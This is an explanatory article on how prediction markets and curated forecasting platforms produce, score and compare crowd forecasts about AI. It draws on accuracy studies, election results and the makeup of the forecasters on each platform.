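# How platform design affects the credibility of crowd forecasts about AI

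## What kinds of forecasting platform are there, and how does each produce its number?

A crowd forecast combines many people's judgements about a future event into one number, usually a probability. The University of Iowa has run small election markets on this principle since 1988. In 2007 a group of scholars, including the economist Kenneth Arrow and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, wrote that such markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making" (quoted in Asterisk, 2026). Researchers, journalists and officials now also cite crowd forecasts about AI, such as when machines will match people at most intellectual work, which company's model will lead next month, and how likely a catastrophe is.

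Forecasting platforms produce their numbers either through trading or by asking people for probabilities. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price can be read as a probability. Polymarket and Kalshi are real-money markets, where contracts pay cash or a cryptocurrency tied to cash. Manifold is a play-money market, and its currency has no cash value. On curated platforms, staff choose or edit the questions, ask people for probabilities, and combine the answers. Metaculus takes forecasts from anyone who signs up, Good Judgment's professional service from people who have forecast well before, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) mostly from invited specialists.

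Suppose several of these platforms ask whether a particular company will have the top-ranked AI model on 31 December. Kalshi settles its weekly version of this question using the rankings on Arena, a website where visitors vote on chatbots' answers. On Kalshi or Polymarket, traders buy and sell until the best standing offer to buy a Yes contract is 61 cents and the best offer to sell is 63, and the site shows the midpoint, 62%. On Manifold, a player who thinks 55% is too low bets play money on Yes, and a formula raises the displayed probability to 58%. Metaculus shows 57%, the weighted median of eighty people's forecasts. An invited panel answers the question in a survey, and the organisers publish the median answer, 50%, some weeks later.

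The figures are made up, but gaps of that size don't necessarily reflect disagreement about AI. The 62% depends on how much money each trader bet, the 58% on the size of one player's bet, the 57% on which forecasters have updated recently, and the 50% on who was invited to the survey and when it was conducted.

### Contracts and prices

A Yes contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Suppose it costs 62 cents and a trader believes the event has a 70% chance of happening. The trader expects the contract to return 70 cents on average, for a profit of 8 cents, and so buys, which pushes the price up. Someone who believes the chance is 50% has a reason to buy a No contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen. It costs about 38 cents and is worth 50 cents to them, and buying it pushes the Yes price down. The price settles when nobody with money to spare thinks it is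 wrong enough to be worth trading on.

The argument for reading a market price as a probability is reasonable but has weaknesses. The price depends most on the traders who stake the most, and the argument ignores fees, risk aversion, and what the money could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens sells for 95 cents. A trader who thinks the event is 97% likely can expect a return of about 2%, which is fine for a week but poor for three years.

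A market has two prices at any moment, a bid, which is the most that anyone currently offers to pay, and an ask, which is the least that anyone will accept. Rahman, Al-Chami and Clark (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, that websites usually display either the last sale price or the midpoint between bid and ask. If the best bid is 45 cents and the best ask is 79, the site may show the midpoint, 62%, though nobody is offering to trade at 62 cents. For the same reason, the displayed chances of five rival AI companies can add up to more or less than 100% without anything having gone wrong.

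Polymarket and Kalshi both run order books, which are lists of standing offers at stated prices. On Polymarket, a trader can create new contracts by turning $1 into one Yes and one No, then keep the one they want and sell the other. Kalshi creates contracts by pairing a person willing to pay 62 cents for Yes with a person willing to pay 38 cents for No, and the two payments make up the dollar that the winner will collect. Either way, the contracts are always fully backed, and the platform need not take a side as a bookmaker does. But because every trade needs someone on the other side, a question nobody wants to trade has no meaningful price.

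Manifold avoids this problem with an automated market maker, a program that will trade with anyone at any time. Whoever creates a question pays a fee in mana, the site's play money. Manifold's *Why does creating a market cost M$?* explains that the fee goes into a pool from which the program trades. Each purchase of Yes raises the price of the next one by a formula. A question about AI that interests only six people therefore still has a live probability, and the first of them can trade without waiting for another. The pool tends to lose to traders who know more than the current price reflects, and Manifold warns people who add to it that they should expect to lose mana. This loss is easier to accept because mana has no cash value. Polymarket also used an automated market maker before it moved to an order book, Rahman and colleagues note.

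Liquidity is how much people can trade before the price moves appreciably. On Manifold it starts from a subsidy, while on Kalshi and Polymarket it depends on other traders. When a market on any of these platforms has little liquidity, one person's bet can shift the displayed probability a long way. Manifold users can reduce this effect by placing limit orders, which are standing offers to trade at a chosen probability, alongside the offers from Manifold's automated trading program.

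### Combining stated forecasts

On Metaculus, a forecaster moves a slider to a probability, such as 40%, and stakes nothing. The platform then uses an aggregation rule to turn many forecasts into one. It keeps only each person's latest forecast, orders these from oldest to newest, gives later ones more weight, and takes the weighted median, the value with half the weight on either side. The forecast in position n has a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with N forecasters, about √N people therefore have to forecast or update before the result changes much, which means ten people out of a hundred, or about forty-four out of 1,900.

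Five forecasters are enough to show what the rule does. Suppose a strong model comes out after the first three have answered.

| Forecaster, oldest first | Forecast | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 9.3% |
| 2 | 25% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 30% | 19.3% |
| 4 | 45% | 25.3% |
| 5 | 90% | 32.0% |

The mean is 42%, and the plain median, the middle forecast, is 30%. The recency-weighted median is 45%, the fourth-lowest forecast, because the three below it carry 42.7% of the weight and adding it brings the total to 68%, past the halfway point. If the fifth person said 50% instead of 90%, the mean would drop to 34% and neither median would move. A median resists a single extreme forecast, and recency weighting lets it respond to news before the early forecasters return to update. On a market, the same five opinions could produce almost any price between 20 and 90 cents, depending on who had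 money and how much they were willing to risk.

To limit stale answers, Metaculus also withdraws a forecast by default after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster confirms it. It hides the combined forecast for a while after a question opens so that the first few answers don't anchor the rest, and it leaves bots out of the default figure. When a question has several possible answers in a group, Metaculus computes each median separately, so the probabilities it gives for which lab will reach a milestone first, for example, may not add up to 100%.

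A more ambitious rule gives good forecasters more weight. Metaculus used one, the Metaculus Prediction, for years before retiring it in November 2024. On questions that resolved in 2021, its error was 0.107 on the Brier scale explained below, against 0.108 for the ordinary median. That improvement is surprisingly small for a sophisticated model, perhaps because taking the median of many people's forecasts already removes most of the error that weighting by skill would remove.

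Good Judgment applies skill earlier, in deciding whom to ask. It grew out of a tournament that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began in 2011. A team led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers, scored them on geopolitical questions, and each year put roughly the top 2% into small groups. These were the first superforecasters, people identified by top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment Inc now sells forecasts by such people and, according to Dawson, in *Prediction markets and crowdsourced futures*, finds new ones through a free public site, Good Judgment Open. Selection of this kind needs a long record, because after ten questions the top 2% are mostly the lucky ones. (Metaculus, which hires its own Pro Forecasters for clients, asks for at least 75 resolved questions and a year's experience.)

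In the IARPA tournament the team also "extremised" its averages, pushing them away from 50%. The reasoning is that if several people each hold a different piece of evidence and each says 70%, the pieces together justify more than 70%. One common method raises the odds to a power, so an exponent of 1.5 turns 70% into 78%. Extremising helps only when the crowd is underconfident, meaning its forecasts are too close to 50%. Metaculus forecasters were clearly underconfident before 2020 and much less so in the years just after, so a correction fitted to the early record would have been too strong for the later one.

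Organisers of an invited panel choose its members for their expertise instead of their past accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit research group, runs LEAP, a series of surveys in which AI specialists and some comparison groups answer the same questions and give their reasons. The institute publishes the median answers and the spread around them. Everyone answers at about the same time, so the institute doesn't need to give recent forecasts more weight. The organisers also know who is in the sample, which is not possible in a market. But the published figures don't change between surveys, however much happens in AI.

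### Scoring the forecasters

Traders make or lose money depending on whether they were right. A curated platform has to score forecasters with a formula, and the choice of formula affects what they will say. The obvious formula, which awards forecasters the probability they gave to whatever happened, rewards exaggeration. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* demonstrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. Answering with the true probability, about 17%, earns 0.72 on average, while answering 5% earns 0.80.

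A proper scoring rule is one under which people do best, on average, by stating what they believe. The Brier score is proper. It is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Someone who believes the chance is q but announces p can expect a score of

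q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The forecaster can't change the first term on the right. The second is a penalty for the distance between belief and stated forecast, and it is zero only when p equals q. A forecaster who believes the probability is 80% has an expected score of 0.16 if they say 80%, 0.17 if they say 90%, and 0.20 if they say 100%.

The log score, also proper, is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome; higher is better and zero is perfect. A forecast of 80% scores −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't. The two rules diverge for forecasts near 0% or 100%. Raising a wrong forecast from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the Brier score, from 0.98 to 0.998, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. This matters a lot for questions about unlikely AI disasters, because the Brier score gives people little reason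 to work out whether they mean 1% or 0.1%.

Metaculus uses logarithmic scores, rescaled so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast earns 100. On that scale, a person who believes an event is 80% likely can expect an average score of +28 for forecasting 80%, +21 for 90% and −34 for 99%. The Peer score, which decides tournament prizes, compares each forecaster's log score with everyone else's on the same question. Each forecaster's share of the prize depends on the square of their summed Peer scores, which rewards outscoring others by a wide margin. Metaculus calls this system "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. In a tournament with few questions, a forecaster who wants the prize money has some reason to gamble rather than report what they believe.

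Calibration is a different property. It is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. *Less Noise, More Truth*, from Metaculus, reports that when the platform's Community Prediction is 70%, the event happens roughly 70% of the time. Good calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Suppose 50 of 100 questions resolve Yes. A forecaster who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.25. Another says 90% on fifty of the questions, of which 45 resolve Yes, and 10% on the other fifty, of which 5 resolve Yes. This forecaster is equally well calibrated but gets a better score, 0.09, because the forecasts also separate the events that happen from those that don't.

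Always forecasting 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25, which is a useful baseline. *Metaculus predictions are much better than low information*, an analysis of older questions posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, put the community's Brier score at 0.127 across all questions and 0.210 on AI questions. It found that simple base-rate forecasts scored about 0.25 on both, so the crowd's edge was much smaller on AI questions. Brier scores depend heavily on how hard the questions are, though, so comparing 0.210 on AI questions with someone else's 0.10 on election questions would not show who forecasts better.

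### The platforms in late 2026

Kalshi and Polymarket together handle 93% of prediction-market volume, according to The Defiant's *Two prediction markets shut down hours apart*. Very little of that trading concerns AI. About 90% of Kalshi's volume is sport, by Asterisk's count, and over 80% of Polymarket's is sport, cryptocurrency prices or elections. Asterisk's analysis, written by a former chief technology officer of Metaculus who now runs an AI forecasting company, found dozens of AI markets on the two sites. Questions about which lab would have the top model on a given date had drawn $25 million, compared with $1.42 billion for questions on government policy.

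Polymarket runs on a blockchain. The US had shut it out, but American traders returned in December 2025 under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal derivatives regulator. Polymarket's staff decide which markets to open. To resolve a question, or officially decide how it turned out, the platform has relied on UMA, an outside oracle that reports real-world outcomes to the blockchain and holds a vote if someone disputes one. Traders can win as much as their stakes allow, but research on 2.5 million wallets, reported by The Defiant, found that 84% of Polymarket traders lost money and only 2% ever made more than $1,000 in profit.

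Kalshi opened in 2021 as the first federally regulated US exchange for contracts of this sort. The company itself lists the contracts, decides their outcomes, and settles them in dollars. The rules for both firms are still changing. In January 2026 the CFTC's new chairman, Michael Selig, announced plans for regulations on prediction markets, according to Paul, Weiss' *CFTC Chairman Outlines Regulatory Agenda for Prediction Markets and Cryptocurrency* (2026).

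On Manifold, any user can write a question, and that user normally resolves it too, using their own judgement. The creator can also choose N/A, which cancels the question and returns everyone's mana, the site's play money. AI questions there range from model releases to long-range speculation. References to cash prizes on the site are out of date. They relate to a sweepstakes scheme that the company adopted in 2024, after concluding in Manifold's *Why pivot* that it "isn't working as a business". Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) described the legal device: customers buy points, receive sweepstakes tokens as a bonus, bet the tokens and cash in their winnings. Selected questions got a second market in "sweepcash", with its own trades and price, alongside the play-money market. Players had to prove their identity, and Manifold's *Sweepstakes FAQ* excluded anyone outside the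 US.

Manifold closed the sweepstakes in March 2025, less than a year after launching it, and went back to mana alone. Users had until 28 March to cash out. Dawson mistakenly dates the end to early 2026. Manifold told its investors that usage had fallen short, that the two currencies confused people, and that looser federal regulation now favoured firms like Kalshi. *Manifold spin-off MNX* announced a separate real-money exchange in early 2026 for trading on AI benchmarks, chip rental prices and the valuations of AI companies.

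Metaculus, a public benefit corporation, is open to anyone and has the widest range of AI questions among these platforms' public listings. Users may propose questions, moderators select and edit them, and only administrators can resolve them. For a few of the most important questions, Metaculus names a person or group in advance to decide the outcome. Forecasters can win medals and, in tournaments, cash. In October 2026, Metaculus listed a median date of September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system and November 2030 for one meeting a more demanding definition. About 1,900 people had forecast the later date, and the middle half of their combined distribution ran from March 2028 to October 2036. Other questions had far fewer forecasters. The 1% chance of human extinction within five years of artificial general intelligence came from 168 people, and a forecast of world income per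 head at the same point came from 18. Many of these questions are conditional, meaning they count only if some other event happens first.

Governments have used crowd forecasting from early on. US intelligence services paid for the tournament that produced the superforecasters. They and British intelligence analysts have also tried internal prediction markets, all of them small, according to Asterisk. The main public programme today is the RAND Forecasting Initiative, formerly INFER, at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. It serves US officials who work on security and technology policy, and its volunteers answer questions on geopolitics and emerging technology, including AI. It bases its questions on decisions officials might need to make, whereas commercial exchanges list questions people will trade on. Metaculus also runs tournaments with government agencies.

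| Platform | Who may take part | What they can win | Who writes questions | Who resolves them | Legal status | AI questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | Traders in permitted countries, including the US since December 2025 | Money | Staff | UMA oracle, with a vote on disputes | US trading under the CFTC; other countries vary | Mostly near-term: leading lab, releases |
| Kalshi | Verified account holders | Money | Staff | The exchange | CFTC-regulated exchange | Mostly near-term: leading model, by Arena |
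| Manifold | Anyone | Mana and reputation | Any user | Usually the question's creator | Play money only since March 2025 | Almost anything |
| Metaculus | Anyone | Medals; cash in some tournaments | Staff, and users with moderators' approval | Administrators | Public benefit corporation; no trading | Broadest: benchmarks to the aftermath of general AI |
| Good Judgment | Anyone on the Open site; selected superforecasters for clients | Reputation; a route to superforecaster status | Staff and clients | Staff | Private company; no trading | Some, within a mostly geopolitical range |
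| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Public volunteers | Mainly reputation | Staff, for officials' needs | Staff | Programme of a non-profit institute; no trading | AI and technology policy |
| LEAP | Invited specialists and comparison groups | No betting returns | Research staff | Research staff | Non-profit research project; no trading | AI only, near-term to decades ahead |

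## Does betting real money make forecasts more accurate?

There is little evidence that betting real money makes forecasts more accurate, although advocates of prediction markets often credit the markets' accuracy to the money at stake. Most of the evidence comes from sport, elections and interest rates, and real money helps in some of those tests but not in others. Nobody appears to have published a scored comparison of forecasts made with and without real money at stake on the same AI questions.

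### What money could add and what it could distort

A trader who learns something early can profit from it, so real money gives people a reason to do research they wouldn't do for free. People also tend to bet more when they are surer, so their stronger opinions count for more. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) set out both arguments and the main objection to them in *Prediction Markets*. A real-money market gives more weight to people with more money, who may have inherited it or earned it through an unrelated skill. In a play-money market, people become rich by predicting well, at least if the site doesn't sell its currency.

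Hypermind, a play-money site that opened in 2014, relies on poor forecasters losing their influence. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) explains that everyone starts with the same sum and nobody gets a refill, so people who forecast badly run out of play money to bet.

The harm from unequal wealth depends on who sets the price. In a working paper covered by The Jerusalem Post, Gómez-Cram and colleagues examined $13.76 billion of Polymarket trading and attributed most of the movement towards correct prices to about 3% of traders. A few skilled people with enough money can correct everyone else's mistakes, but only on questions that interest them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes a $686,000 market on how many times Elon Musk would tweet in a week. Kalshi's traders spent about a third as much, $236,000 in total,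 on 24 races for the US House of Representatives in 2024, according to *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026).

### Play money against real money

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues ran what they believed was the first direct test, comparing two sites' forecasts for 208 games in the 2003 American football season. On TradeSports, a betting exchange, people traded an average of $7,530 on each contract. On NewsFutures, about 100 people traded each game with play money, and the players with the most play money could bid for a few prizes. The researchers recorded each site's last price before noon on the day of the game.

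Real-money and play-money forecasts were about equally accurate, with Brier scores of about 0.219 and 0.218 respectively. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in a forecasting contest with 1,947 human contestants. After fourteen weeks, the play-money market NewsFutures ranked 11th and the real-money market TradeSports ranked 12th. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, but the scoring left little room for favouritism.

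This result is weaker evidence about AI forecasts than about football forecasts. As the researchers acknowledged, sports reporters and existing betting markets had already studied every team closely, so NewsFutures players could be well informed without any financial reason to do research. The two sites' prices also differed by only 3.4 points on average, so neither site had much chance to be more accurate than the other. Still, each site's prices seem to have reflected some information that the other's lacked. In theory, a trader could have made 4.8% by betting on TradeSports according to NewsFutures prices, and 8.0% by betting on NewsFutures according to TradeSports prices, so the best forecast probably lay between the two.

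Rosenbloom and Notz (2006) found that real-money markets were significantly more accurate than play-money markets on non-sports events. They used a sequential test, which adds events one at a time until the evidence favours one side. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) cites this result alongside the sports result in its literature review. One plausible explanation for the difference is that money motivates traders to do research, whereas sports journalists already provide it for free on sporting events. If so, the 2006 result is the better guide to AI questions, where much of the relevant information is scattered or hard to interpret.

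Play-money prices on Manifold are quite reliable by the time a market closes. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the price histories of thousands of Manifold markets. On events outside the creator's own life, outcomes matched final prices to within 0.9 percentage points on average, although the median market had only 12 traders besides its creator. When users asked about their own goals, such as going to the gym, the event happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final price implied. Traders can't supply information that none of them has, which presumably also limits forecasts of a lab's unannounced plans.

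Play-money traders can also look up the real-money price, which complicates comparisons. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting venues during the 2024 US presidential race and estimated that Polymarket and the betting exchange Betfair together contributed nearly 85% of the new information in prices. If Manifold users partly copy Polymarket, equal accuracy on the two sites wouldn't show how well Manifold would forecast alone. Few of the recent comparisons can rule out such copying.

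### Trading against asking

Whether trading produces more accurate forecasts than asking people for probabilities is a separate question from whether cash matters. The best evidence on trading is *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov and colleagues, 2017), which randomly assigned people to the two methods. More than 2,400 participants forecast 261 events over two seasons of a geopolitical tournament. Some traded in a market that ranked them by earnings. Others stated probabilities and competed on Brier scores, alone or in teams of up to 15 (Penn Almanac, *Prediction polls more accurate than prediction markets*).

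The market beat the simple average of the stated forecasts, but the teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and adjusted the result for over- or underconfidence. The teams' advantage was greatest early in long-running questions, when people most often want a forecast about AI milestones. The researchers left out superforecasters, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, so the result doesn't depend on an elite group.

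The traders in this experiment competed for rank, so it can't show what cash stakes would have added. Seer's *An article shows a method over performing prediction market* makes this objection to a related study, *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019), arguing that a market without monetary incentives is not a real one. That is a fair criticism of any claim to have beaten real-money markets. It has less force against the study's other finding, that combining market prices with people's stated probabilities was more accurate than using prices alone, which means the prices did not capture everything people knew.

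Good Judgment has since tested its superforecasters against Polymarket, where people bet real money. Karvetski's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares the two on 25 interest-rate decisions by four central banks. Over 1,756 daily forecasts, the superforecasters' average score was 0.135 and Polymarket's was 0.159 (lower is better). The superforecasters also scored better on 76% of days.

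Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which sells the winning forecasts. The effective sample is also much smaller than 1,756, because all the forecasts for one meeting share a single outcome, leaving only 25 separate results. Karvetski partly addresses this by averaging within each meeting first, which gives 0.102 against 0.126. A harder problem is that superforecasters differ from Polymarket's traders in their selection and forecasting practice, and also in staking no money. The test is decent evidence that a carefully chosen panel can beat an open market on interest rates, but not that removing the money would improve Polymarket.

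Markets have done better against ordinary professional forecasters. Crane and Strumpf cite a 2026 study in which Kalshi's markets predicted inflation and unemployment figures at least as accurately as Bloomberg's survey consensus.

### Comparing scores fairly

Differences in how hard the questions are can easily affect scores more than differences in skill. Suppose Kalshi asks each week whether the current leader will still top the Arena ranking on Friday, and the true chance is always 95%. Metaculus asks whether various labs will release a new model this quarter, and the true chance is always 60%. Even if both crowds give exactly the right probability every time, Kalshi's expected Brier score is 0.0475 and Metaculus's is 0.24, which looks about five times worse only because its questions were harder.

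Timing can distort scores just as badly. Suppose two platforms run the same question for 100 days. Both crowds give the event a 60% chance for the first 60 days, 80% for the next 30 and 98% for the last ten, and the event happens.

| When the researcher takes the forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Midpoint, day 50 | 0.16 |
| Every day, averaged | 0.108 |
| Every day from day 61, because the platform opened the question late | 0.030 |
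| Last day | 0.0004 |

Actual comparisons have both problems. *Prediction Markets* (2026), by the trading firm Keyrock, covers more than 540,000 resolved markets and puts the Brier scores of Kalshi and Polymarket near 0.09. Servan-Schreiber's Hypermind report gives 0.199 for Kalshi and 0.165 for Polymarket. It uses the price at each market's midpoint and includes only questions with close counterparts on other platforms.

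In the same report, Servan-Schreiber recalculated the two averages as if each site had Hypermind's mix of topics, which is mostly elections and geopolitics. Kalshi's score improved to 0.151 and Polymarket's to 0.155, which put Kalshi ahead. Much of Kalshi's original gap behind Polymarket came from about twenty sports markets, on which it scored 0.336, worse than forecasting 50% every time. Hypermind scored 0.119, but on its own questions, and Servan-Schreiber reasonably concludes only that the three are in the same range.

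The choice of questions also affects scores within a single platform. The Metaculus crowd scored about 0.21 on AI questions overall, but 0.237 in one small sample.

A fairer method is to score only questions that appear on several platforms, and only for the period when they were open on all of them. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* did this for 64 questions that a bot had copied from Metaculus to Manifold, many of them about the war in Ukraine. Metaculus scored better, but it also had far more forecasters per question, and the same analysis raises the possibility that Manifold would have scored better with equal numbers. Metaculus also had an advantage because its staff had chosen the questions for its own users.

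Larger matched datasets now exist. Brier.fyi, run by a developer known as wasabipesto, collects data from Kalshi, Manifold, Metaculus and Polymarket and supplied the matched markets for the Hypermind report. Manifund's *Comparing forecasting platform accuracy* describes another project, which had matched 43 questions across Polymarket, Metaculus and Manifold. Its team kept finding errors in the data and held back the results. Matching is slow, partly because two questions with almost the same title can have different deadlines or resolution criteria.

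### The 2024 elections and betting limits

Two teams scored the exchanges on their 2024 US election contracts and ranked them in opposite orders. Clinton and Huang (2025), in *Prediction Markets?*, studied more than 2,500 political markets over the last five weeks of the campaign. Crane and Strumpf scored the presidential race day by day and other races separately, using some data from Kalshi.

| Exchange | Limit on each trader | Markets that predicted correctly (Clinton and Huang) | Brier score on the presidential race (Crane and Strumpf) |
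|---|---|---|---|
| PredictIt | $850 per contract | 93% | 0.219 |
| Kalshi | No comparable cap | 78% | 0.185 |
| Polymarket | No cap | 67% | 0.166 |

Clinton and Huang in effect counted how often the price was on the right side of 50%. They specify in a revised abstract of *Prediction Markets?* that they used prices from election eve. Counting this way is crude because it treats 51% and 99% as equally good. It also penalises sites for honest uncertainty. If a site gives 67% to each of a hundred events and 67 of them happen, it is perfectly calibrated but scores only 67%.

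The exchanges also listed different types of contract. Polymarket in particular had many novelty contracts, such as whether a candidate would say a certain word in a speech. Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025) reports that after Clinton and Huang adjusted for contract type, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt was still the most accurate. Markets with more trading were no more accurate than those with less. This counts against the view, also expressed in Asterisk, that more bettors make markets more accurate.

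Kalshi's head of media relations, Jack Such, dismissed the study in DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* and argued that calibration is the true test of accuracy. Kalshi does well on that test, but it's an easy one for much of what the exchange lists. In the Hypermind report's calibration data, 88% of Kalshi's 347,373 markets had a midpoint price between 45% and 50%, and about 46% of those resolved Yes. Prices like that are well calibrated without being very informative. (Kalshi's remaining markets were also well calibrated, with an average error of 0.7 points.)

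Clinton told DL News that accuracy mattered less to the paper than its finding that exchanges priced the same outcome differently and that their daily price changes were largely unrelated. This suggests that traders were often reacting to each other instead of to political news. On 62 of the 65 days before the election, the prices of the Trump and Harris contracts didn't add up to $1.

A more basic weakness of Crane and Strumpf's presidential ranking is that it rests on one event. In the final month, the uncapped markets gave Trump an average chance of 57% to 60%, PredictIt gave him 53%, and the poll-based models gave him 50% to 51%. Because Trump won, the forecasts that leaned furthest towards him were bound to score best. The ranking would have reversed if Harris had won, because a steady forecast of 60% for Trump scores 0.16 if he wins and 0.36 if he loses (lower is better), while 50%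 scores 0.25 either way.

Astral Codex Ten's *Congrats To Polymarket, But I Still Think They Were Mispriced* calculates how little one election should change anyone's mind about which forecast was right. Metaculus and Manifold gave Trump about a 50% chance of winning, and the real-money markets gave him about 60%. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that 50% was the right figure would have put the odds at 9 to 1. Trump's win was 1.2 times as likely if 60% was right, so the odds fall to 7.5 to 1, and that person should still be 88% sure.

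In August 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both gave Francesca Hong about a 95% chance of winning the Wisconsin governor's primary, and she lost by less than half a percentage point, according to Fortune (2026). Kalshi's founders replied that one outcome doesn't invalidate a forecast. They were right, and for the same reason, one outcome can't validate a forecast either.

Results from other races are more mixed. In the 2022 midterms, FiveThirtyEight's poll-based model scored better than Polymarket, PredictIt and Manifold, according to Asterisk's *Prediction Markets Have an Elections Problem*. PredictIt's traders had given Republicans a 72% chance of taking the Senate (*How good are election prediction markets?*, 2022), but Democrats kept it. In 2024, Crane and Strumpf found Kalshi only slightly ahead of FiveThirtyEight across nineteen Senate races, with a score of 0.090 against 0.094 (lower is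 better).

In the 24 House races, FiveThirtyEight was clearly more accurate, scoring 0.192 to Kalshi's 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi had opened its House contracts only six days before the election, and they drew just $236,000. The sample is small, but this is the result one would expect if money improves forecasts mainly by attracting informed traders. Most AI contracts probably resemble these House contracts more than presidential ones.

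Crane and Strumpf also argue that betting limits make prices less accurate. A trader who thinks the price is wrong could otherwise keep buying until it moves, but under an $850 limit, correcting it takes many such traders, and people who bet on the candidate they like have more influence. On PredictIt in 2016, registered Republicans put 58% of their shares on Trump, compared with 36% for registered Democrats. On Kalshi in 2024, among people with more than 100 trades, the side they took was unrelated to how their local area voted.

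Clinton and Huang, on the other hand, worry that without a betting limit one rich trader can dominate the price. A French trader known as Théo at one point held more than 20% of Polymarket's Yes shares on a Trump win. Théo was right, so Polymarket's lack of a limit looks good in hindsight. In the smaller contests that both PredictIt and Kalshi listed, the difference nearly disappears, at 0.193 against 0.182 in the presidential races in Georgia and Wisconsin and 0.119 against 0.117 in two Senate races. On this evidence, it's hard to say whether limits help or harm, and the effect may be small.

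### Evidence on AI questions

None of the comparisons above separates AI questions from other topics. The closest is the Hypermind report's category for science, technology and health, where Polymarket scored 0.103 and Kalshi 0.192. Each score is based on fewer than forty markets, and the two platforms' questions were different, so the gap is weak evidence about which platform is more accurate.

Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* compares market prices with expert opinion on several scientific topics. In mid-2026, Polymarket gave a 34% chance that the year would be the hottest on record, and the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather gave 28%. Such comparisons show how far traders and experts disagree, but judging who forecasts better would require known outcomes and many more questions.

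A proper test on AI would be simple to design, but it could take years. Someone could copy Kalshi's weekly question about the top-ranked model to Manifold and Metaculus, with identical resolution criteria, and record all three forecasts at the same moment each week. If the true gap in Brier scores were 0.02, and the gap on individual questions typically differed from that by 0.1, the test would need about 200 questions, or nearly four years, to have a good chance of detecting it. Questions about distant milestones would take far longer, and few traders want to lock up money in them.

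In the best-known comparison of crowds on AI questions, which began in 2021, forecasters on Hypermind competed for prizes but staked no money. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned the forecasts of how well the best AI systems would do on four benchmarks, or standard tests, by June 2022 and in later years. On MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, the best score in mid-2021 was about 7%. The crowd expected it to reach about 13% a year later, but it reached about 50%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, the crowd expected 57% and the result was about 68%. Other groups also underestimated AI progress in this period.

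For June 2023, Steinhardt compared several groups' forecasts on the same benchmarks. The Metaculus crowd did best, while Hypermind's forecasters again expected too little progress on MATH and MMLU. Nobody on either site had staked money, so something else must explain the difference, perhaps who took part or how recently they had updated their forecasts.

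## Who forecasts AI on each platform, and which groups have been right?

Almost every group that has forecast AI's abilities has underestimated how fast they would improve. AI specialists have usually come closer than superforecasters or the general public, and one self-selected crowd of AI enthusiasts got most of its benchmark forecasts for 2025 roughly right. This ranking is less reliable than it looks, because a few years of unusually fast development probably account for most of the misses.

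### Who takes part

Kalshi and Polymarket accept anyone who may legally bet there, and few come to bet on AI, since most of Kalshi's trading is on sport. The $25 million traded on which lab will lead could come from 25,000 people with $1,000 each or from 250 people with $100,000 each, and Asterisk warns that some high-volume markets may have few traders. The best evidence on who these traders are comes from Kalshi's 2024 election markets. In anonymised records that Kalshi gave Crane and Strumpf, 86% of traders were men and half were under 30, though Kalshi's AI markets may attract a different crowd.

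A typical Manifold market has only about a dozen traders besides its creator, and Chen and colleagues found that computer programs make nearly a fifth of those traders' purchases. Well-known AI questions draw more people. By July 2025, 173 people had traded on *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of the Millennium Prize problems, which are seven famous math problems. Mathematicians had solved only one by July 2025.

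A few Metaculus questions, such as its best-known one on the date of general AI, attract many forecasters, but the rest attract few. By late 2025, 230 people had answered a question by the user isinlor (2020), *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, but by June 2026 only 17 had answered Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Many people also forecast only occasionally. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, 1,130 people entered the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, a general forecasting tournament, but only 54 answered most of the questions.

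The Forecasting Research Institute chooses who forecasts on its LEAP panel. It recruited 339 experts: 119 people who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. Most of the economists and just over half of the computer scientists are professors. Only 20 of the industry members work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, so people who might see unreleased models make up about 6% of the panel's experts.

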